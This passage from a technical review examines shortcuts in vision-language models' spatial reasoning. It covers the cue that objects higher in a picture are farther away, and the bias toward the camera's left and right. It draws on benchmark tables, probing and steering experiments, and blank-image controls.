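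CV-Bench-3D has 600 depth questions, of which 363 are consistent, 65 counter-heuristic and 172 ambiguous. A model that used only the height rule, and guessed at random on the ambiguous questions, would get 363 + 86 = 449 right, or 75%. Comparing the bottom edges of the boxes around the objects, which lie closer to where the objects touch the ground, works even better. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) found that the object with the lower edge was nearer in 85% of the 600 photographs. EmbSpatial-Bench, a benchmark of indoor scenes, is more skewed towards consistent examples under the original height rule, with 976 consistent, 129 counter-heuristic and 101 ambiguous.

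The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, that Min and colleagues measured in May 2026. The first three are general open models from 2024 and early 2025. RoboRefer is built on NVILA and trained for robotics on more than 20 million examples, some with depth images.

| Model | EmbSpatial, consistent | EmbSpatial, counter | CV-Bench-3D, consistent | CV-Bench-3D, counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 63.5 | 34.9 | 93.1 | 75.4 |
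| NVILA-Lite-2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 87.0 | 59.7 | 98.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |

Every model did worse on the counter-heuristic examples. On CV-Bench-3D, a model that used only the height rule would score 100% on the consistent examples and 0% on the others, so all five must also use other evidence. EmbSpatial's figures look worse partly because its depth questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, compared with 50% on CV-Bench-3D. The counter-heuristic photographs may also be harder for reasons unrelated to height, such as one object hiding part of the other.

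Relying on height can be reasonable, because objects higher in a picture are usually farther away. Cui and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers followed this rule on 84.9% of the unambiguous CV-Bench depth questions, exactly the share on which the rule is correct. The model therefore didn't overuse the rule, but it departed from it in only some of the photographs where the rule fails.

Cui and colleagues also gave each patch the height code of its mirror-image row without changing the pixels. This changed 51% of the answers that had followed the height rule and 17% of those that had contradicted it, so the model's use of the rule seems to depend on the image encoder's height code. Scrambling the rows had a similar but weaker effect, and the pattern did not appear on EmbSpatial-Bench.

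### Moving objects around a tunnel

Min and colleagues built SpatialTunnel to change an object's height in the picture without changing its distance. The scene is a computer-generated corridor, 2 m wide and 2 m high, with the camera looking down the middle. Two objects stay at fixed depths while each moves through 16 positions around the floor, walls and ceiling, giving 16 × 16 = 256 arrangements. Each arrangement has 12 versions with different shapes, colours, sizes and lighting, for a total of 3,072 images. The same object is always farther away, so the images test whether a model's judgement of distance stays the same when height changes.

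The questions ask whether one object is closer to, or farther from, the camera than the other. There are four versions of each question, two with the answer "yes" and two with "no", so a model that always says "yes" gains nothing. The probability of "yes" is

p = σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no),

where ℓ_yes and ℓ_no are the raw scores the model gives the two words, and σ is the logistic function, which turns their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The correctness score v is p if the right answer is "yes" and 1 − p if it is "no". If "yes" leads by 1, for example, p is 0.73, and a model that should have said "no" gets 0.27. The gap is the mean of v over consistent arrangements minus its mean over counter-heuristic ones.

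Min and colleagues could not get the raw scores from OpenAI's and Google's models, so they also counted plain yes/no answers. In the table, "2M" marks a version they trained on two million extra spatial examples.

| Model | v, consistent | v, counter | Accuracy (%), consistent | Accuracy (%), counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.57 | 0.49 | 71.8 | 43.4 |
| Molmo-7B, 2M | 0.70 | 0.63 | 79.5 | 67.3 |
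| NVILA-Lite-2B | 0.50 | 0.47 | 51.0 | 41.9 |
| NVILA-Lite-2B, 2M | 0.88 | 0.75 | 99.8 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.78 | 0.36 | 65.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 2M | 0.65 | 0.35 | 68.1 | 33.5 |
| RoboRefer-2B | 0.82 | 0.77 | 95.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.95 | 0.88 | 95.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-5.2, default | – | – | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | – | – | 98.0 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 90.5 | 93.3 |

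Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest gap in v, 0.42, and answered only about a third of the counter-heuristic questions correctly. Reasoning before answering made a large difference to GPT-5.2's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better when the height rule was wrong.

The two measures can give different results. The original Molmo has a gap of only 0.08 in v but 28 points in accuracy. Its probabilities stayed close to one half, where a slight preference for the wrong word lowers v only slightly but makes the whole question count as wrong in the accuracy score.

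The tunnel still allows another positional shortcut. A point on a wall at distance r from the camera's axis appears fr/Z pixels from the centre of the picture, so the farther object usually appears nearer the centre. A model that used this rule would do well in every part of the tunnel without using any other depth cue.

In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (October 2026), Zou and Marttinen ran a harder version of the test in rendered rooms where objects could float at any height. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B answered 98.6% of the questions correctly when the nearer object was lower and larger, but only 7.4% when the nearer object was higher and both were equally large. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 94.4% to 42.8%. Losing the size difference as a cue may explain part of each drop, but it can't explain scores below 50%.

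The effect was smaller in real photographs. There Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 89.2% to 75.0% and LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B from 86.2% to 46.5%.

### What more spatial training data does

Min and colleagues trained Molmo, NVILA and Qwen2.5-VL on growing mixtures of five spatial datasets. They write that the bias intensifies with more data, even as overall accuracy improves, but their results are more mixed than that. The table gives accuracy on consistent examples minus accuracy on counter-heuristic ones, in percentage points.

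| Model and benchmark | No extra data | 80,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo, EmbSpatial | 28.6 | 31.1 | 35.6 | 31.1 | 25.8 |
| NVILA, EmbSpatial | 21.9 | 42.2 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, EmbSpatial | 22.1 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Molmo, CV-Bench-3D | 17.7 | 23.3 | 32.6 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| NVILA, CV-Bench-3D | 34.4 | 20.8 | 22.8 | 16.9 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, CV-Bench-3D | 20.1 | 9.7 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 8.2 |

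The claim fits Qwen2.5-VL on EmbSpatial-Bench, where the gap widened from 22.1 to 36.9 points. Accuracy on the consistent examples rose from 54.7% to 60.9%, while accuracy on the others fell from 32.6% to 24.0%, about the level of guessing. NVILA's gap on CV-Bench-3D nearly closed instead, because it answered 61 of the 65 counter-heuristic questions correctly after the extra training, up from 26 before. For Molmo, the gap on both benchmarks widened until 400,000 training examples and then narrowed.

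Accuracy on the counter-heuristic examples is a better guide than the gap alone, because the gap can shrink when a model gets worse and widen when it improves. On CV-Bench-3D, Qwen2.5-VL's gap fell from 20.1 to 8.2 points because its accuracy on the consistent examples dropped from 75.5% to 62.0%, while its accuracy on the counter-heuristic ones hardly changed. On SpatialTunnel, NVILA started near chance with a gap of 0.03 in v. After 400,000 examples the gap was 0.27, although v on the counter-heuristic arrangements had risen from 0.47 to 0.54. A model that guesses has no gap, and it may develop one as it starts to use the picture.

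The two-million-example mixture differs from the smaller ones in composition as well as size. In mixtures of up to 800,000 examples, each dataset supplies a fifth of the data. At two million, SPAR-7M and RefSpatial together supply 57%, and SAT drops to 9%. Some of the change at the last step could come from this shift.

NVILA's results also depend on the benchmark. The training that nearly closed its gap on CV-Bench-3D only reduced its gap on EmbSpatial-Bench from 21.9 points to 19.6. RoboRefer and Qwen3-VL-235B also have much smaller gaps on CV-Bench-3D (3.5 and 7.3 points) than on EmbSpatial-Bench (27.3 and 31.6). One reason may be that all three score above 90% on both kinds of CV-Bench-3D example, which leaves little room for a gap.

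### "Above" and "far" inside the model

Min and colleagues also examined how the models represent spatial relations. They asked a model two questions about the same picture, such as "Is A to the left or right of B?" and "Is B to the left or right of A?", and recorded its internal vector at the last token of each question. Subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what the questions share and leaves the effect of reversing the relation. They repeated this for many pictures to get a set of difference vectors for each of six relations: left, right, above, below, far and close.

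The first measure, coherence, shows whether a model represents a relation in a consistent way. For distance, the researchers reverse the "close" vectors so that all of them should point towards "far", then average the cosine of the angle between every two vectors. A result of 1 means that they all point the same way, and 0 that they have no common direction. The second measure, the entanglement index, compares the average vectors for height and distance:

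¼ [cos(above, far) + cos(below, close) − cos(above, close) − cos(below, far)].

Opposite relations have nearly opposite vectors in these models, so the index is close to the cosine of the angle between "above" and "far". If the two were independent, the angle would be 90° and the index 0. RoboRefer's index of 0.36 corresponds to an angle of about 69°, and NVILA's index of 0.55 after training on two million examples corresponds to about 57°.

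Distance was the least coherent of the three axes in every model, and its coherence tended to rise with counter-heuristic accuracy. In NVILA, extra training raised distance coherence from 0.05 to 0.10 while accuracy on the counter-heuristic EmbSpatial examples rose from 27% to 41%. RoboRefer had a coherence of 0.18 and an accuracy of 60%. Qwen2.5-VL's coherence barely changed, and its accuracy fell. Coherence measured on SpatialTunnel also correlated with counter-heuristic accuracy on EmbSpatial-Bench (0.76) and CV-Bench-3D (0.80), so it partly predicts accuracy on pictures other than those used to measure it.

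These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the models are versions of the same three, so they are not independent. The vector at the last token probably also reflects the answer the model is about to give. If a model gets many distance questions wrong, some of its difference vectors will point the wrong way, which lowers coherence, so coherence may partly measure accuracy.

The entanglement index is a poor guide on its own. The original Molmo had an index of 0.28, lower than RoboRefer's, but got only 35% of the counter-heuristic EmbSpatial examples right.

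A model can also represent the correct depth order and still give the wrong answer. Zou and Marttinen averaged the vectors of the image tokens covering each object, subtracted one average from the other, and trained a linear classifier to predict from the difference which object was nearer. On the rendered scenes where height was misleading, the classifier for Qwen3-VL-8B was right 99% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 42.8%.

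They then strengthened this signal inside the model by moving the two objects' vectors further apart along the readout's direction. This raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy to 71.4%, whereas telling the model not to rely on size or height had lowered it to 36.0%. On photographs the gain was smaller, from 75.0% to 80.6%, and Gemma-4-31B got worse. The edit isn't a general remedy, since it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on CV-Bench depth questions from 95.7% to 93.5%.

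### Size and sharpness

Models may use other features of the picture in the same way. In *PGT*, Assouel, Bar and colleagues (2026) noticed that models' answers and written reasoning tended to treat higher objects as farther away, and larger, sharper or more detailed ones as closer. When ViGoRL-3B compared a door with a lamp, for example, its reasoning mentioned that the door was lower in the picture, larger and more detailed.

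The evidence for sharpness is thin. It comes from examples of written reasoning, which may not show what determined the answer.

Min and colleagues tested the effect of size properly in a second version of SpatialTunnel, where they made the farther object larger and the nearer one smaller in steps. Between the two extremes, v fell from 0.89 to 0.64 for Molmo and from 0.90 to 0.69 for NVILA, both trained on two million examples. It fell by only 0.06 and 0.04 for the original Molmo and NVILA, but they were close to guessing throughout. RoboRefer started at 0.80 and dropped by only 0.06.

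Height in the picture was a stronger cue than size in eight of the eleven models that Zou and Marttinen tested, and it is also more reliable. In real photographs, the lower object was closer in 76% of pairs that differed clearly in height, while the larger object was closer in 58% of pairs that differed clearly in size.

### Training on shapes drawn over photographs

Assouel and colleagues propose a remedy called procedurally generated tasks. A program draws simple shapes over a training photograph and adds a question about them, so no human has to label the answer. Some questions ask whether a green box is above, below, left or right of a red one, or what a box's coordinates are. Others ask how many circles have a given colour, which of three labelled points is closest to a fourth, or which circle has the same colour as another. A green box has no usual place in a scene, so the model can't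 answer from learned patterns about real objects.

They first used these tasks while building new models from existing image encoders and language models. With Llama-3-8B as the language model, accuracy on CV-Bench-3D rose from 61.1% to 70.8%. They also fine-tuned finished models on 5,000 examples drawn on plain grey backgrounds. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 79.3%, close to the 79.9% it reached with 5,000 examples from existing datasets of real pictures. Stronger models gained less. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 83.5% to 84.6% and InternVL3-8B from 85.7% to 86.0%.

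Most of the benefit for depth came from the distance task, which asks about labelled points. In the Llama-based model, the average over CV-Bench-3D and the depth questions in BLINK rose from 60.8% to 72.9% with all the tasks, but only to 61.7% without the distance task. It still reached at least 68.4% when any other single task was left out. Putting more shapes in each picture sometimes lowered the score. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the same average fell from 61.4% with one task per picture to 54.8% with three.

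It is surprising that comparing distances on a flat picture should help with depth. Assouel and colleagues suggest that models use the same internal mechanism for both. Another possible explanation is a shortcut in CV-Bench-3D, where half the questions are about which of two objects is closer to a third. Dan found that on 80% of these questions, the object nearer to the third in the picture is also nearer in the scene. A model that learned to compare distances in the picture could therefore improve on these questions without learning anything about depth. This would not explain the improvement on BLINK's depth questions, but the average doesn't show how large that improvement was.

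After the training, LLaVA-NeXT-8B correctly identified the closer object in several photographs where it had previously chosen the larger one. But Assouel and colleagues did not compare consistent and counter-heuristic examples before and after the training, so their results do not show whether it reduced the height shortcut.

### Newer models

In November 2026, Dan tested three newer models on the CV-Bench depth questions. Overall, Claude Opus 5.5 got 98.2% right, Gemini 3.6 Flash 95.7% and GPT-5.5 95.0%. On the 88 photographs in which the object with the lower edge was farther away, they got about 90%, 77% and 80% right, respectively. These photographs are 15% of the set but account for 60–82% of the models' errors. Object size made no reliable difference.

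The models did much better on rendered scenes with some objects on pedestals. On the 16 questions where height was misleading, two models got all 16 right and the third got 15. Dan suggests the errors on photographs may come from scenes where it is hard to see what the objects are standing on. The photographs may also be harder in other ways, so the gap is an upper limit on the effect of height.

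### When the answer depends on a second view

The height shortcut could also cause errors in questions that are not about distance. In the earlier example, the left-right order of the cup and bowl from the second camera depends on R cos θ + D sin θ, where R is the cup's offset to the right and D is its extra depth, both judged from the first camera.

Suppose the cup is 30 cm to the left of the bowl and 20 cm nearer to the first camera, so R is −0.3 and D is −0.2. The cup is on a cake stand, which makes it appear higher than the bowl. A model that mistakes height for distance gets the sign of D wrong and uses +0.2. For a camera at 90°, the cup is 20 cm to the left of the bowl, but the model places it 20 cm to the right. The model's left-right answer is wrong at every angle between about 56° and 124°. At 180° the error has no effect, because sin θ is zero.

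Questions about camera movement are vulnerable too. A model that compares the shifts of near and far objects will get the direction of movement backwards if it confuses which objects are nearer.

Min and colleagues, Zou and Marttinen, Cui and colleagues, and Dan all tested the height cue on single pictures. Some of Min and colleagues' training data contained questions about several views, but their tests of the cue did not. Dan also used a second camera for some rendered scenes, but those scenes were built to test other cues. In those scenes, all the objects stand on the ground, and the lower object was the nearer one in all 480 questions about which object is closer.

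A direct reversal test would place two cameras facing each other across the table and ask which object is closer to each camera. The cup on its stand appears higher than the bowl in both pictures, so the height rule makes it the farther object both times. The cup is farther than the bowl from the second camera but nearer to the first, so the rule gives the wrong answer for the first picture.

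## Left and right from another viewpoint

If a person facing the camera has a cup at their left hand, the cup appears to the right of the person in the photograph, so whether it is on the left or the right depends on the reference frame. A model that reads left and right off the picture always uses the camera's frame, even when the question asks about the person's. Fan, Yin and Li (2026), in *OrientSAM*, call this the camera-centric shortcut. Questions asked from the viewpoint of another photograph, like MindCube's question about the white jar, can lead to the same mistake.

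### When the picture gives the right answer

The formula for two cameras, R cos θ + D sin θ, also works for a person. The person's heading replaces the second camera's, and R and D now give the cup's position relative to the person. The table shows what happens to a cup that appears on the right.

| Heading | How the person appears | Where the cup is for the person | Copying from the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
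| 0° | From behind | On their right | Always correct |
| 90° | Side-on, facing left | Behind them, on their right if it is farther from the camera than they are | Correct for half of all positions |
| 180° | From the front | On their left | Always wrong |

If objects are equally likely to lie in any direction from the person, copying is correct with probability 1 − θ/180°. At 45°, for example, it is correct 75% of the time.

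A second shortcut is to copy the camera's left and right when the person has their back to the camera and swap them when the person faces it. This rule gives the correct answer at both 0° and 180°, so only tests at headings in between can detect it.

In March 2026, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues tested headings all the way round the circle (*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*). Their pictures show a room from above, with a symbol on the floor in front of a figure and slightly to one side. The models had to decide whether the symbol was on the figure's left or right. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50%.

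| Model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 59 | 44 | 19 |
| o4-mini | 86 | 66 | 63 | 80 |
| o3 | 61 | 56 | 50 | 66 |

GPT-4o's results resemble copying. The results of o4-mini, which reasons before answering, resemble the second shortcut, and o3's do so more weakly. A test that used only figures facing towards or away from the viewer would have made o4-mini look much better at taking another viewpoint than it was.

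### One turn of the head, two questions

*SPINBENCH* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 2,739 questions about objects, cars, faces and tabletop scenes. The viewpoint moves around the scene in controlled horizontal steps, and the questions name the reference frame. The April 2026 version covers 43 models, up from 37 in an earlier version, *AxisBench* (2025). People answered 91.2% of the questions correctly, and the best model, GPT-5, answered 78.5%.

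One task uses two photographs of a person who has turned their head. The question is which way they turned, either from the viewer's perspective or from the person's own. The two perspectives give opposite answers. Zhang and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. The table shows these scores converted to approximate percentage accuracy.

| | Viewer's perspective | Person's own perspective |
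|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 17 |
| Molmo-7B | 97 | 17 |
| InternVL3-38B | 66 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 81 | 78 |
| People | 63 | 81 |

Gemini and Molmo evidently detected which way the head had turned, but they mostly answered both questions from the viewer's perspective. GPT-5 adapted its answers to the question. People did worse when asked about the viewer's perspective, so the wording itself may be confusing.

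Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are strongly biased towards the viewer's perspective, but Gemini did better from the other perspective in one of their tasks. When asked to choose the photograph showing the left or right side of a person's face, it scored about 69% when the sides were defined from that person's perspective and only 14% when they were defined from the viewer's. People usually call a cheek "left" from its owner's point of view, so Gemini may have been following the most common use of "left" and "right" in each task.

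A third task asks how two objects on a table would appear from another side. In one variant, the text states their arrangement in the original view, so the model doesn't have to work it out from the picture. GPT-4o always correctly identified which object would be closer from the back, where near and far swap. From the left or right side, near and far become left and right, and GPT-4o scored about 44% on which object would be on which side. GPT-5 scored 100% and 76% on the same two kinds of question, and people scored 98% and 94%. Poor vision therefore can't explain GPT-4o's failure on the side views.

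Many models are inconsistent even without a change of viewpoint. SpinBench asks which object is on the left and then, about the same picture, which is on the right. It counts the pair as consistent if the model gets both questions right or both wrong. GPT-5 was consistent on 97.1% of pairs and SpaceThinker-3B, a small model trained for spatial reasoning, on 11.1%. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so a much lower rate suggests that the model often named the same object both times.

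### Errors by the direction a person faces

Fan and colleagues call a left-right question consistent if the answer as seen in the picture matches the answer from the person's viewpoint, and a conflict if the two differ. In July 2026 they reported that eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged 63.8% accuracy on consistent questions and 39.9% on conflict questions in the ViewSpatial benchmark.

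Fan and colleagues also report that models gave the picture's answer on 60.1% of conflict questions. Because there are only two possible answers, this figure is 100% minus the accuracy. It is more informative to compare how often a model gives the picture's answer when that answer is right and when it is wrong. GPT-4o gave it on 80% of consistent questions and 54% of conflict questions, so it took some account of the person's viewpoint. The average model hardly adjusted, giving it on 64% and 60%. LLaVA-v1.5-13B gave the picture's answer less often when it was right (36%) than when it was wrong (60%), so its errors don't fit the camera-centric shortcut, although Fan and colleagues count this model as an example.

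Fan and colleagues then split the conflict questions by which way the person was facing. On ViewSpatial, accuracy was 58.5% when the person had their back to the camera and 38.0% when they faced it. Accuracy also fell on Spatial-MM (from 62.5% to 24.2%), but only slightly on 3DSRBench (from 48.2% to 45.7%). Conflicts are rare when the person has their back to the camera, because left and right in the picture then usually match the person's own left and right. The paper doesn't report how many such conflicts there were.

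### Giving the model an angle

Their remedy, also called OrientSAM, gives the model each object's heading as part of the input. A direct way to do this would be to supply the angle φ as a single number, but 359° and 1° would then look far apart although they are almost the same direction. OrientSAM uses a Fourier encoding instead:

γ(φ) = [sin(2ᵏφ), cos(2ᵏφ)], for k = 0, …, K − 1.

With K = 2, this gives four numbers: sin φ, cos φ, sin 2φ and cos 2φ. Between 359° and 1°, cos φ is the same and sin φ differs by only 0.035. The left-right formula, R cos θ + D sin θ, also needs the first two numbers, though its angle may start from a different direction. A model that has these two numbers, the horizontal offset and the depth has every term in the formula.

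The model uses learned matrices to convert the encoding to the right length, then adds it to the object's visual features and to the embedding of its name. Each object also gets three tokens, one each for appearance, depth and orientation, so the model can attend to orientation separately from appearance.

Several existing models produce the training data. A vision-language model selects suitable photographs from large web collections, a detector finds the objects, and a segmentation model traces their outlines. Another model estimates depth, and each object is assigned the median depth within its outline. An orientation estimator supplies each object's heading and a confidence score, and Fan and colleagues keep only headings that score above 0.98. A program turns these measurements into questions and answers. This produced 50,000 examples about the orientation of single objects and 100,000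 about relations from another viewpoint, and they added 400,000 general examples. In a manual check of 200 of the viewpoint questions, 93% had the right objects and a correct answer.

Training follows a curriculum in which the model first learns to predict the heading of single objects, then to answer questions about relations between objects. The second stage uses the standard loss on the target answer, with no extra penalty for answering from the camera's viewpoint.

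### Results and ablations

The table compares OrientSAM with other models by percentage of correct answers. SpatialRGPT is a spatial model that uses depth. APC-Vis uses outside vision models to rebuild the scene from the requested viewpoint before a vision-language model answers.

| Model | Spatial-MM, camera's view | Spatial-MM, other view | ViewSpatial, direction from a person | 3DSRBench, orientation | 3DSRBench, several objects |
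|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 37.6 | 39.9 | 30.1 | 37.6 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.2 | 37.3 | 32.7 | 50.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 75.6 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 35.2 | 58.9 |
| SpatialRGPT | 89.8 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 65.4 | 50.5 |
| APC-Vis | 92.2 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 79.4 | 47.0 |
| OrientSAM | 89.4 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 77.8 |

OrientSAM beat APC-Vis by only about one question out of 132 on Spatial-MM's other-view questions. Its lead on ViewSpatial is larger. On 3DSRBench's height questions, which don't depend on heading, it scored 56.7%, below GPT-4o's 74.4%.

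The ablations add the parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Spatial-MM, other view | ViewSpatial, direction from a person | 3DSRBench, orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.4 | 34.6 | 41.2 |
| Fine-tuned without orientation input | 43.2 | 42.1 | 50.4 |
| With orientation input, no curriculum | 76.3 | 74.3 | 72.8 |
| Full OrientSAM | 87.3 | 85.0 | 81.8 |

Most of the gain came with the orientation input, but its encoding also mattered. Accuracy on Spatial-MM's other-view questions was 75.3% with the angle as a single number, 83.1% with one frequency (K = 1) and 87.3% with two (K = 2). A third frequency brought no further gain.

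A control experiment makes the role of orientation less clear. Fan and colleagues replaced each object's orientation token with one from another example showing the same kind of object. Accuracy on the same questions fell to 66.4%, which is 21 points below the full model but 23 points above fine-tuning without orientation input. More than half of the gain over plain fine-tuning therefore remained. They suggest that other structured cues account for this remaining gain. Typical headings may also contribute, because if most people in the photographs face the camera, another person's heading will often be roughly right.

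If most of the people in the images face the camera, a model that always swapped left and right would also score well. Separate scores on consistent and conflict questions would reveal this, but Fan and colleagues report them for other models and not for OrientSAM.

### Missing perception or missing use

OrientSAM partly teaches the model to use a person's heading, which could remove the shortcut, and partly supplies a heading that the model can't perceive. Fan and colleagues describe the outside estimators as tools for building training data. In one test, however, they changed the estimators' outputs while keeping the trained model fixed, and its accuracy on 3DSRBench fell from 76.0% to 74.7% with headings shifted by 5° and to 62.7% with a shift of 50°. The model must therefore receive those estimates when it answers, and its answers depend on them. A stricter test would turn every heading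 by 180°, which should swap each left-right answer.

Telling a model which way a figure faces isn't enough by itself. When Fan and colleagues added the angle to SpatialRGPT's prompt, the model scored 41.2% on Spatial-MM's questions about another viewpoint, barely above its usual 39.6%. Prunty and colleagues drew an arrow showing where each figure was looking, because the models struggled to tell, but GPT-4o still failed when the figure faced the other way.

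Models may also know that the view from another position is different without being able to work out what it is. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (February 2026), Wang, Li and colleagues showed 103 models a card with characters on it and a toy monkey sitting behind it. When asked what the monkey saw, the models repeated the camera's view in about 76% of answers. In 90% of their answers, a subset of 24 models correctly recognised that the monkey's view was different. The 9% accuracy on the main question is harder to interpret, because the answer key turns the characters upside down, so that "d" becomes "p", as if the card lay flat on a table. But the card stands upright, so from behind, the characters would be mirrored or hidden.

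The image encoder probably isn't the main obstacle. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper (2026) used the encoder outputs of four models to predict how far a picture or object had been rotated. The predictions were accurate to within about 3°, although the models themselves failed when asked for the rotation. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers trained each predictor on rotations of a single picture in steps of 1° and tested it on the remaining angles of that picture. The rotation was also within the picture, like turning a photograph on a table, which is different from a person turning round. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) found that, for bicycles 5 or 10 metres away in driving scenes, a simple classifier could recover the heading from the encoder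 of Ovis2.5 but not from the later language layers.

*Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* (Leonard and Murray, 2026) provides better evidence. Leonard and Murray trained the 2023 model LLaVA-1.5-13B to write down a person's heading before answering, and left its image encoder unchanged. On their small main test, the original model got every question right when the person's view matched the camera's and every question wrong when it was reversed. After training with special tokens for body position and heading, the model got 95–100% of the reversed questions right. Training with the same information in ordinary words brought it to 85%. The encoder must therefore have passed on enough information about heading for the language model to learn to use it.

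*LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with Qwen3.5. The model predicts where a person's front, left and up directions point in the picture, a simple program draws them as arrows, and the model answers using the marked picture. Training first teaches the model to predict the arrows, then uses GRPO with a reward only for the final answer. The image encoder again stays unchanged. Disturbing the arrows lowered accuracy, so the model uses them. Arrows from an external orientation estimator had already helped considerably before any training, which suggests that the original model was limited both in perceiving the heading and in using it.

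A person's heading in one photograph doesn't show where a second camera stood. On MMSI-Bench, whose questions involve several images, OrientSAM scored 27.0%, compared with 25.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 25% for guessing.

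## Blank pictures and mirrored position codes

Several of the studies above found that a simple classifier could read a spatial relation from a model's internal state even though the model answered wrongly. This could mean that the model has the right information but fails to use it. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, June 2026) tested this interpretation by removing the picture and found that it was wrong for one kind of question.

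Their questions come from the ViewSpatial benchmark and ask where one object is relative to another from the camera's perspective. Of the 1,047 questions whose answer lies on a single axis, 518 are about left and right, 376 about above and below, and 153 about front and back. The model chooses between two opposites, so guessing scores 50%. Most of the experiments use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025.

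### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. When Qwen2.5-VL is about to answer, each layer holds a vector h for the last token of the prompt. The probe learns weights w and an offset b so that w·h + b is positive when the correct answer is "above" and negative when it is "below". Liao and colleagues trained each probe on four fifths of the questions and tested it on the rest.

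Steering tests whether changing the vector h changes the answer accordingly. The researchers averaged the vectors for questions with the answer "above", subtracted the average for "below", and added a multiple of this difference to h. As they increased the multiple from negative to positive, the probability of "above" rose from 55% to 85%. The same procedure worked for left and right. For front and back, the effect was reversed, and adding the vector for one answer made the model less likely to give it.

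They also tried amplifying the above-below signal already present in layers 20–24, which pushes the representation of each question further toward "above" or "below", whichever it already leaned toward. Accuracy on above-below questions rose from 59% to 79%, and left-right accuracy hardly changed. The same edit in early layers had no effect. A probe could tell above from below with 94% accuracy, and the edit seemed to help the model use that information.

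### The same questions with a gray picture

The control was to replace each photograph with a gray rectangle of the same size and ask again. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Axis | Probe | Model, photograph | Model, gray picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right | 84.9 | 82.4 | 49.4 |
| Above-below | 94.1 | 58.5 | 59.6 |
| Front-back | 77.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |

Left-right accuracy fell to chance without the photographs, so the correct answers had depended on them. Above-below accuracy stayed the same. Front-back accuracy rose from far below chance towards chance, so something in the photographs had led the model to the wrong answer.

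The edit that had seemed to bring out the model's knowledge of above and below raised its score by 21 points with the photographs and by 19 with gray rectangles in their place. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from something other than the content of the photographs.

Liao and colleagues describe this as a default towards "above". With the photographs, the model got about 99% of the "above" questions right and 40% of the "below" ones. But a model with only a bias towards "above" would average 50% over the two answers, and this one averaged 70% with or without the picture. The wording must have helped, probably through the names of the objects, since a lamp is usually above a table and a rug below it. The probe may have picked up the same cue, and the edit may have let the cue outweigh the bias towards "above".

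The front-back probe's score is also less impressive than it looks. The model was wrong on 69% of these questions, so a probe could score 69% just by decoding the model's answer and reversing it.

### Other replacements for the picture

A model might fail on a gray rectangle because the input is unusual rather than because the evidence is missing, so Liao and colleagues repeated the test with black pictures, random noise, the original photograph with its patches scrambled, and a photograph from a different question about the same axis. The scores below are averages over the two opposite answers, so a model gains nothing by favouring one.

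| Axis | Original | Gray | Black | Noise | Scrambled | Wrong photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right | 82.6 | 50.7 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 54.1 | 50.7 |
| Above-below | 69.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 66.5 | 60.5 | 68.6 |
| Front-back | 31.6 | 46.3 | 44.2 | 42.7 | 48.9 | 45.7 |

The wrong photograph is the best control because it is an ordinary input. It gave nearly the same result as the gray rectangle on all three axes. Scrambling lowered the score on above-below questions by 9 points, which Liao and colleagues still count as no change.

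### Fourteen models

The researchers ran the basic tests on thirteen more open models. The table gives accuracy with the photographs, again averaged over the two answers.

| Model | Left-right | Above-below | Front-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 65.8 | 57.5 | 38.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 86.0 | 89.5 | 30.9 |
| InternVL3-14B | 88.0 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.5 | – | 52.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.3 | 75.9 | 43.0 |
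| Gemma-3-27B | 69.8 | 78.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.7 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.6 | 69.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.7 | 94.6 | 22.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 75.3 | 66.6 | 37.8 |
| Pixtral-12B | 70.8 | 74.5 | 42.2 |
| SpaceOm | 75.6 | 65.3 | 47.3 |
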